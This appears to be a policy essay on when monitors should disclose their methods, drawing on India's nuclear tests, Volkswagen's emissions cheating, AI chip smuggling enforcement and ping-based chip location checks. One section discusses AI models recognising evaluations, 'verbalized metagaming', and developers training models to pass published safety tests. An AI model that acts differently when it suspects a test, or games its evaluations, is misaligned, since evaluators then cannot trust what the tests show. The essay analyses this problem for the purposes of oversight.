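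The case for disclosure is stronger when adapting has a cost. The first row for adapting violators assumes that adapting is free, which it usually isn't. If bringing the risk of being caught down to 10% cost each violator 0.6, that cost plus the expected penalty of 0.5 would come to 1.1, which is more than the gain from violating. Those who did not adapt would face the original 40% risk and an expected penalty of 2. All 100 would therefore comply, even though the method would catch only a tenth of those who adapted.

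A weak method can also be enough to deter violators when it adds to other methods. Suppose violators face a 12% risk of being caught by monitoring they know about, and this is too low to deter them. Adding an independent method that catches 10% of those who would otherwise escape raises the total risk to about 21%, which can be enough to make them comply.

However, the agency must estimate the surviving probability before it discloses anything. It could ask one of its own teams to try to beat the method, but smugglers may find a way around it that the team missed. Because disclosure can't be undone, the agency has a reason to wait when the estimate is very uncertain, although in the example each round of waiting lets 60 violations through.

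### India's nuclear tests

India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran in 1974. In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for another test there. Burr (2013), who edited a collection of declassified records on the episode, describes analysts puzzling over cables that seemed to change shape between photographs. The evidence was "clear as mud", in the words of one message.

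By 10 December the State Department was worried enough to order a protest. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, met the Indian prime minister's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire" on India. President Clinton called the prime minister, Narasimha Rao. The State Department had wanted to avoid public statements, but *The New York Times* reported the preparations on 15 December, and India did not go ahead with a test.

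In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) writes that many observers credited the protest with stopping the test. But Rao may never have intended to conduct it. Burr concludes that he authorised the preparations but was not going to go ahead with the test, and a State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that this would be "vintage Rao". American officials could not be sure of that in December, and their protest at least gave Rao another reason to stop.

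Indian officials presumably already knew that American satellites passed over Pokhran, but the photograph could show them which activities American analysts took as signs of a test. The satellites reportedly still detected more activity at the site in the spring of 1996, and the Clinton administration again urged India not to test, as Fair recounts in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (2005). But the satellites missed at least one nuclear device that Indian scientists had placed in a test shaft.

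In March 1998 a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party took office, having promised to arm India with nuclear weapons. It decided on 8 April to conduct nuclear tests and carried them out on 11 and 13 May. American intelligence agencies did not warn of the tests. Pakistan conducted its own on 28 May.

Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, makes the strongest case that the 1995 disclosure helped India surprise the United States. In his account, Indian officials came to understand very well what imagery analysts looked for, and they prepared the 1998 tests without producing those signs. They also kept the plan from senior ministers, disguised their communications and assured American diplomats that there would be no surprise. Best writes only that the protest may have given India some insight into American capabilities. Indian officials could also have learned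 from the newspaper story and, as Burr points out, from earlier episodes.

After the tests, the director of central intelligence asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to investigate the failure. Jeremiah's report is secret, but Best summarises the conclusions he gave reporters. Analysts had wrongly expected the Indian government to reason as they did, and Jeremiah wanted outside experts to challenge them. The agencies collected more satellite images than their staff could study, and they coordinated their satellites, intercepts and human sources badly. Jeremiah blamed Indian secrecy and American failings about equally. He accepted that the earlier disclosures had probably done some harm but thought they had probably also averted a test.

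Burr reports that satellite images could have provided early warning in 1998 if anyone had analysed them in time. If so, India's concealment was incomplete, and more analysts might have defeated it. Fair notes that Pokhran had been busy before the decision to test, which made a small increase in activity hard to spot. Analysts may also have become complacent after their success in 1995. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, suggests that India's earlier retreat under pressure helped convince them that it would not test in 1998 either.

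Many of the American officials Fair interviewed in 1999 believed that they could not have dissuaded the BJP government from testing even if they had known its plans. If they were right, the disclosure may have delayed an Indian test by more than two years while depriving the United States only of a warning it could not have used. That would make the disclosure worthwhile. A monitor that can still stop violations, such as a customs agency that can seize chips at the port, has more to lose by showing its evidence.

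### Volkswagen and undisclosed emissions tests

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets federal emissions standards. The EPA checked this in a laboratory by running cars through driving cycles that were public and the same for every manufacturer.

Volkswagen installed software that recognised the emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while the test was running, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The software was in nearly half a million diesel vehicles (Yacobucci, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, 2015) and fooled the EPA for seven years (Daly and Krisher, 2015). The published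 test had almost no chance of catching a manufacturer willing to write such software.

Researchers outside the government, from West Virginia University and the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars on the road and found far more pollution than the laboratory results implied. The Hill's *Watchdog* credits them with the discovery and describes the EPA's own tests as legacy systems that the software had fooled. According to Fox Business' *Audit*, outside experts later told government auditors that there had been no clear red flags for regulators to spot. Reading the old test results more closely would therefore probably not have helped, and the EPA needed a different test.

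On 25 September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to every car manufacturer. The letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), told them to expect extra tests alongside the standard ones, in conditions that a driver might reasonably meet in normal use. These tests were meant to find software like Volkswagen's. Bunker said they might take more time and put more miles on the test cars, but did not describe them. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," the EPA official Christopher Grundler said, according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

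The EPA had told manufacturers that the tests existed, why it was running them and how they might affect certification, and withheld only their content. The emissions limits stayed public, so honest manufacturers still knew what their cars had to achieve. But they could reasonably worry about failing an unseen test, since emissions vary with speed, temperature and load. The EPA's promise to test only in normal driving conditions reduced that risk but did not remove it.

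The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concludes that the agency's new controls give reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the auditors' description of the tests, which include random variations on the standard cycles, new cycles and on-road measurements with portable equipment. It also reports that the new procedures detected defeat devices, the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, at one or more other manufacturers. By 2018, anyone could read what kinds of test the EPA used, but a manufacturer still could not predict which one a particular car would face.

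The EPA introduced road tests and secret laboratory cycles together, so its later success does not show how much the secrecy contributed. Road tests need less secrecy because, if a test is indistinguishable from ordinary driving, a carmaker can be sure of passing only by keeping the emissions controls on in ordinary driving. A new laboratory cycle needs more, because engineers who knew the cycle could program the software to recognise it.

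### Private questions for AI models

People who test AI models keep some of their questions private for similar reasons. Developers train models on a lot of text from the internet, so test questions and answers posted online may end up in the training data. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the published questions.

Like Lazear's exam, a safety test covers only a small part of what matters. Suppose a regulator publishes 200 dangerous requests that a model must refuse. The developer could train the model to refuse those 200 but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. The regulator can avoid this by publishing the types of request it will test, a few samples and the pass mark, while keeping most of the test requests private.

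Outsiders cannot check whether private questions are sound, so they have to trust the evaluator or an independent reviewer. The questions also lose their value with use. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see every question, so the evaluator must either write new ones or rely on the developer's promise not to train on the old ones.

Keeping a test private also does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so, citing the model's system card, a developer's technical report on a model's abilities and safety. The problem has continued in 2026. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.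 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. It also reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded.

These findings do not show that the model behaved better in 41.1% of cases because it had recognised a test. Volkswagen wrote its software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, though, good behaviour during a test may not continue in ordinary use. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after it had trained the model, which keeps those exact tests out of the training data, but the model could still recognise them as tests.

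Evaluators can make their tests more like ordinary work, or examine records of what a model does for real users. Examining records is more like measuring a car's emissions on the road. Evaluators could announce that they do this and keep secret only which records they will examine, although users may object to outsiders reading their conversations.

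## Covert investigation of AI chip smuggling

Chip exporters can prepare for some of the checks they face, such as licence applications and customs declarations. They may learn about others, such as hidden trackers, only from rumours, news reports or an arrest. US enforcement relies on both open and covert checks, and smugglers have reportedly tried to defeat both.

### How BIS finds diverted chips

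Exporters can foresee licensing data more easily than the other four kinds of information BIS uses to find diversion, because they fill in the application themselves. They have to name the buyer and the intended use, so a smuggler needs a buyer who looks legitimate. Licensing data exist only where the law requires a licence. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how companies sent billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to Megaspeed, a cloud company, without a licence because on paper it was based in Singapore. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for most such sales to Singapore, so BIS should at least see an application.

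Exporters also know that customs offices record their shipments, but they can't predict which comparisons an analyst will make. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, since the two customs offices may classify the same goods differently. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Southeast Asian trade data with corporate and Chinese government records and identifies three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities. Both analysts published their methods, and Chinese agencies could respond by releasing fewer records.

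Tips are harder to foresee, because smugglers know that a colleague or competitor might talk to BIS, but not who will or when. Companies that discover a violation can also report it themselves, usually hoping for a lighter penalty, and an employee who is secretly diverting chips may get no warning. Intelligence is the least foreseeable of the five, because a smuggler can't know which messages or informants an agency has access to.

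The fifth method is the end-use check, in which officials visit a customer abroad to confirm that the goods are there and being used as promised. Exporters know that BIS makes these visits, and customers sometimes know the date. The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers with such notice had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines. The technology policy analyst Gregory Allen quoted this investigation in written testimony to a House committee in 2025.

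BIS also depends on governments along the smuggling routes. In 2025, under US pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips. According to the Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), Malaysian officials stopped servers in transit between two Asian countries that were described in the paperwork as electric components. The shipper could foresee the permit rule and apparently tried to avoid it by lying about the contents.

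Tavenner cautions against expecting these methods to stop all smuggling. The broad aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, which would reduce future diversion even if it deterred no other smugglers.

### Estimates of smuggling and what they leave out

The estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 is close to the median of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates as follows, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets.

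| Period | Earlier estimate of chips smuggled | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

The three medians agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the Chinese resale market from CNAS.

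Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. One starts from the chips that indictments and press investigations describe leaving legitimate supply chains, and scales the total up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles. The combined median estimate is equivalent to the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

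This estimate of the total number of smuggled chips depends on what share has been detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. It had no direct measurement for chips, so it drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). If investigators and journalists know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1 million at a rate of 10%.

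It is very hard to tell whether any enforcement method deters smugglers, because investigators don't know how many chips they miss. Suppose smugglers move 400,000 chips in one year and investigators learn of 100,000. BIS then announces a new method, and the next year investigators learn of only 50,000. The announcement may have worked, halving smuggling while the detection rate stayed the same. Or smugglers may have moved 400,000 chips again and hidden them better, so that investigators found one in eight instead of one in four.

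Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of alleged chip diversion. Discovering one more ring of that size could double known smuggling even in a year when actual smuggling fell.

Epoch AI's detection rate also differs from the detection probability that matters for deterrence. It counts a chip as detected even if investigators learned of it only after it reached China, because catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier shipments. Smugglers care about being caught and punished, and policymakers want to stop the chips before they arrive. The chance of either outcome could be well below 25%.

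Prices in the Chinese resale market might be a better indicator. If smuggling became riskier, dealers should charge more per chip. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price. But the premium also rises when Chinese demand grows or the US bans another chip, so a price change alone wouldn't show that the risk had changed.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) made the hidden trackers public on 13 August. Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic told the reporters that the authorities used it only on selected shipments that were under investigation and that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. BIS typically takes part, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes do too.

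Five other people who worked in the AI server supply chain knew about the trackers. They said the devices were usually hidden in the packaging of servers made by Dell and Super Micro. One Dell shipment in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. The five did not know who had installed the devices or where along the route they were installed.

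Dell told Reuters it was not aware of a government programme to track its shipments, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. Nvidia denied installing secret trackers in its products, according to Nation Thailand. Both companies' statements could be true even if agents hid trackers in the shipments, because one of Reuters' sources said agents can do this without a company's knowledge. The source said agents may also tell a company about a tracker if it is not a suspect, and the company may consent.

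Agents install some trackers with administrative approval and others with a warrant from a judge. The trackers help build cases against people who profit from diversion, and a warrant makes it easier to use the location data as evidence in a criminal trial. The tactic is much older than the chip controls. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Agents have since tracked other controlled goods, such as aeroplane parts.

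To track a crate of chips, agents have to let it move instead of seizing it. If the tracker fails or a smuggler removes it, they may lose both the chips and the evidence. They presumably accept this risk because seizing the crate would reveal only one shipment, and following it might lead them to the warehouse, the broker and the buyer.

Car owners installed LoJack without knowing who would steal the car, so the risk of being tracked could deter any thief. Agents, however, put trackers only in chip shipments they already suspect, so a smuggler who is confident that nobody suspects him has little reason to expect one.

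### What the Reuters report changed

Many smugglers already knew about the trackers. Two of Reuters' sources were resellers in China who regularly searched diverted servers for them, and another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers. Earlier in August 2025, US prosecutors had charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. An affidavit in the case quotes a message telling one of them to check a batch of servers for a tracker: "you must look for it carefully".

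The report confirmed what people like these already believed. Newcomers, honest customers and foreign governments probably learned more from it. It may have deterred some would-be smugglers, but others could learn from it to check inside the servers as well as on the boxes.

No public data show whether the report increased deterrence or reduced detection. Reuters could not establish how often agents had used trackers, so there is no baseline. A before-and-after comparison would also be unreliable because Washington had lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in July 2025. Epoch AI notes that this seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips at first. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 can't show the report's effect either, because Epoch AI produced them by dividing an annual estimate according to assumptions about the market.

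The cost of searching for trackers is unlikely to deter smugglers. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply about $31,000 a chip, or $250,000 for an eight-chip server. An hour's search by a technician paid $50 would add 0.02% to that cost. Smugglers have more reason to worry about missing a tracker. If agents hide three devices in a shipment and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one 27% of the time. A hurried searcher may also stop looking after removing large trackers from the outside.

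But a smuggler who finds even one tracker learns that the shipment is under investigation. He can abandon the route, warn his partners, or leave the device in a Malaysian warehouse so that the servers seem to have stayed there. Investigators can therefore lose more than the shipment they were following.

### The Chinese response and trust in American products

Two days after the report, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a commentary accusing the United States of having the "instincts of a surveillance empire" and warning that customers would "look elsewhere" if they came to see American chips as Trojan horses (Zhang and Woo, 2025, *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*). The state-run China Daily reported that Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, also predicted that customers around the world, not only in China, might abandon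 US products (Ma, 2025, *US tracking device claims under lens*).

The evidence that this happened is thin. Ma quotes an unnamed distributor who found demand for the H20 lower than expected, and an unnamed engineer whose company was not eager to buy it. Both were discussing a chip that Nvidia could sell legally in China, and they spoke a few weeks after China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in it. The low interest they described may have had nothing to do with trackers in smuggled shipments.

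A secret tracking programme gives honest buyers a reason to worry. A hospital in Thailand that orders a server can't tell whether it contains a tracker, what the device records or how long it stays active. Anonymous sources said that agents track only shipments under investigation, but buyers can't hold anyone to that assurance. The US government could publish the rules for using trackers, including who must approve them and whether agents may open a server to install one, without revealing which shipments contain them. Smugglers would learn little from these rules that Reuters has not already reported.

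More openness would probably not satisfy Beijing, which has also criticised openly declared location checks like those proposed in the Chip Security Act. The case for publishing the rules depends on customers in other countries, who have less reason than Beijing to object to export controls and more reason to care how the United States enforces them.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. The company described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and said it had cooperated with investigators,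 according to a Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis.

According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, prosecutors allege that from about 2024 the defendants arranged sales of at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, from where they went on to Company-1. Company-1 was the final customer on paper, but brokers then allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

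The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 allegedly bought, and the indictment does not claim that all of it reached China. It gives a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth more than $510 million allegedly went there. It also alleges that Company-1 could not have used the quantities it was buying and that most of its servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China.

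Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1 was buying more and more, so they put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines, so that auditors would think the equipment had never left Southeast Asia.

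The Commerce Department planned its own visit for December 2025 to verify that the servers were at the location listed in the paperwork. According to the indictment, before the visit Sun and another broker unpacked dummy servers, loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer in order to move them, and put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Prosecutors have surveillance footage of people using hair dryers on the labels.

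If the allegations are true, the conspirators knew that an inspector would count boxes and read serial numbers, and they prepared for it. The Information had described a very similar trick a year earlier. The Commerce Department could have made the visit harder to fake by arriving without notice or asking the customer to switch on some of the servers. It could also have checked the electricity supply. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which would need at least 80 megawatts to run. A buyer could not fake that much electricity use with false leases and stickers, but could claim that the servers were still in storage.

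Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Sun admitted obstructing justice and conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea supports the government's account of the scheme, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang knew or did.

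### Jensen Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges nine months earlier, an Nvidia spokesperson had called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective".

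In the written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. He promised that Nvidia would share information with the government and described new posts for a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence.

Senators also pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a separate case from Super Micro's. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. Huang told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire complains that Huang would not or could not tell the senators how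 many chips Megaspeed had received, the figure they most needed to judge the damage.

McGuire also cites reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, and that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. If so, the list blocked only Nvidia's direct sales, because distributors who did not know about it had no reason to refuse Megaspeed's orders. Telling distributors might have alerted Megaspeed to an investigation, but it would have cut off this supply. Nvidia could also have told BIS of its suspicions in confidence, and BIS could then have warned other sellers or watched the next shipment.

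### Trackers, inspections and prosecutions as deterrents

Of the three methods, hidden trackers are probably the best at producing evidence and the worst at deterring people who have not yet attracted attention. A location record can contradict a false invoice in court, but trackers deter only smugglers who have heard of them and think they may be under suspicion. The resellers who talked to Reuters knew about trackers and kept trading. The threat made them search more for trackers but did not reduce their shipments.

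An inspection that smugglers can foresee affects many more people, because every large buyer has to consider how to pass it. Cheating takes work, and the alleged Super Micro scheme needed thousands of dummy servers, people to relabel them, false leases and a cooperative auditor. These cost little compared with the $2.5 billion involved, so the expense alone would not have deterred the scheme. But the extra work may have made it easier to prosecute, because each added participant could become a witness, and someone filmed relabelling dummy servers will struggle to claim an honest mistake about export rules.

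A well-publicised prosecution affects perceived risk most directly, because an arrest is more convincing than an agency's claim to have good methods. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned companies in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) that prosecutors were treating such violations as serious national security crimes that could lead to long prison sentences. Singh and colleagues reported that Super Micro's shares fell 8% after the indictment. That drop gives other manufacturers a reason to check their own customers more carefully.

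The alleged preparations for the Commerce inspection took place in the same month as the Gatekeeper announcement. This is poor evidence that prosecutions don't deter smuggling. People who have already diverted servers need to hide it whether or not they plan to divert more, and news of arrests may make them hide it more carefully. The people a prosecution could deter are those who have not yet begun, and they leave no record when they decide against smuggling.

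Prosecutions also deter some people much more than others. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but a broker who stays in China is largely out of reach, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there. In 2024 journalists found more than 70 distributors advertising these chips online. If investigators identified half of all smugglers, and 90% of those identified in the United States were punished but only 5% of those identified in China, an executive in the United States would face a 45% risk of punishment and a broker in China a 2.5% risk. Publicity should therefore work best on the executives, contractors and freight agents whom a smuggling ring needs outside China.

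Delay weakens deterrence further. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around 2024, and the public learned of the charges in March 2026. For about two years, anyone who knew of the scheme could see large profits and no arrests. Investigators may have needed much of that time to gather evidence in secret, but servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars allegedly reached China while the scheme was running.

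The three methods can support one another. BIS can announce that it will inspect large buyers, keep the date and some of the tests secret, and watch what suspected smugglers do beforehand. A smuggler who prepares for the visit then creates new evidence, and others learn from a later prosecution that faking an inspection is dangerous. The Super Micro footage would fit this pattern if investigators were already watching when the labels came off. If they obtained it only afterwards, the smugglers came much closer to fooling the inspectors.

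## Chip location checks whose design is public

A hidden tracker loses most of its value once a smuggler finds it, and customers who know what an inspector will count can stage the inspection. Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century by designing systems that stay secure when an opponent knows how they work. Some American researchers and legislators want to check the location of AI chips with a method that would be hard to beat even if smugglers could study it in full.

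### Kerckhoffs's principle

In two 1883 articles on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should expect the enemy to get hold of its cipher system and should choose one that remains safe when that happens. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver share, should need to be secret, and they should be able to change it whenever they like. The modern form of this rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a security system should stay secure when everything about it except its keys is public.

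A key is easier to keep secret than a design because few people need to know it, whereas everyone who builds, operates or repairs the system has to know something about its design. Replacing a leaked key can also take seconds, while replacing a design can take years. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for mistakes. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through a public competition in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break one another's entries. The government still uses AES to protect classified documents, even though anyone can read how it works.

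Most monitoring methods have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can stay secret while the rest of the method is public. If BIS finds diverted chips by reading warranty claims, the only secret is that it reads them, and BIS cannot replace that secret if it leaks. Random inspections come closer, since an agency can publish everything except the dates and draw new dates if they leak. Ping-based location verification relies on cryptographic keys inside the chips.

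### How a ping limits where a chip can be

The method times signals between a chip and trusted servers to calculate the chip's maximum distance from them. The first of its five steps happens once, in the factory.

1. The manufacturer stores a private key inside the chip and keeps the matching public key on file. The private key produces digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.
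2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare a reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not another machine closer to the server.

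Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the signals can't have covered more than 200*t* km in total. They had to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most half that far away:

maximum distance = (200 × *t*) ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the export licence is for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The result rules out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take nearly 20 ms. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur.

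Real replies are slower than the formula assumes, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and every millisecond the chip spends producing its signature adds 100 km to the result. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 8 ms to reply instead of the theoretical 3, and the server could then place it only within 800 km. These delays make the check less precise, but they can only make the chip look further away. An owner can add to them by holding up the reply, but can't make the chip look much nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why this makes delay-based checks harder to fake than satellite navigation. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the radio signals it picks up, so someone with a transmitter can feed it false ones.

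The figure of 200 km per millisecond depends on an assumption about the route. Signals cross air or empty space at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a radio or laser link for the whole distance could reply within 10 ms from 1,500 km away. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, which would still rule out Hainan in the Singapore example.

Chips near a border are much harder to check. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within 1.4 ms, the time light takes to travel that distance and back through fibre. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each reply time, but near a border the regulator would probably still need a server very close to the data centre or an inspector on site.

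### Keys, timing and the use of results

The private keys have to stay secret. Someone who copied a chip's key could put it in a machine near the server and pass every check while the chip was somewhere else. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler who wanted to hide 10,000 chips would have to steal 10,000 keys. A thief who stole the keys that the manufacturer uses to vouch for all its chips could do far more damage.

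Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change, which is difficult with chips. If a key built into a chip's hardware leaks, the manufacturer may have no way to replace it once the chip is abroad.

BIS could also keep the timing of checks secret, though this matters less than for site visits. A ping uses almost no resources, so the server could send one every hour. An operator can't move 10,000 chips from China back to Malaysia in an hour, even if it knows the schedule.

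BIS has more reason to hide how it uses the results. Chips stop replying for innocent reasons such as repairs, power cuts and storage. Suppose BIS checks 1 million chips, 1% of those with honest owners don't reply in a given week, and smugglers have taken 2,000 chips that never reply. BIS then has about 12,000 silent chips, of which only one in six was smuggled. It can't visit them all, so it needs a rule for choosing, perhaps based on how many chips went silent together or who sold them. A smuggler who knew the rule would keep each batch just too small to trigger a visit. Honest owners need to know how long a chip can be offline before they must account for it, so BIS could publish that deadline and keep its rule for choosing visits secret.

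### What the check would miss

The check can't locate a chip that is disconnected from the internet. Smugglers would work this out even if the design were secret, and they could run diverted chips on a closed network in China. BIS would then know that the chips had stopped replying, but not where they had gone. Investigators could still find and question the last declared owner. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have lacked the keys to send valid replies, so the buyer would have had to claim that thousands of servers were switched off.

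The owner also controls the computer around the chip and might tamper with the software that handles the checks. To prevent this, the chip would need to prove that it was running approved software, which adds another component that could have faults.

A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a server in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The reply to a ping would be the same in both cases. This limitation matters more now that BIS also controls remote use.

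The design can be public while some of its faults are kept secret. If engineers found a bug that let owners fake replies, publishing it immediately would help smugglers. A regulator could follow the usual practice of security researchers, who report such bugs to the manufacturer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish them.

### The CSET study

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five categories of chip location checks: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes ping-based checks, GPS, and techniques that estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

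The authors required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. All the others fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. Security is the criterion closest to Kerckhoffs's principle, since a method that an informed owner can easily fool works only if the owner doesn't understand it.

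They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This is a strong result within the model, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not trials with real smugglers. Running millions of them guards against a bad guess about one input, such as an inspector's travel costs, but not against a mistake that all the scenarios share.

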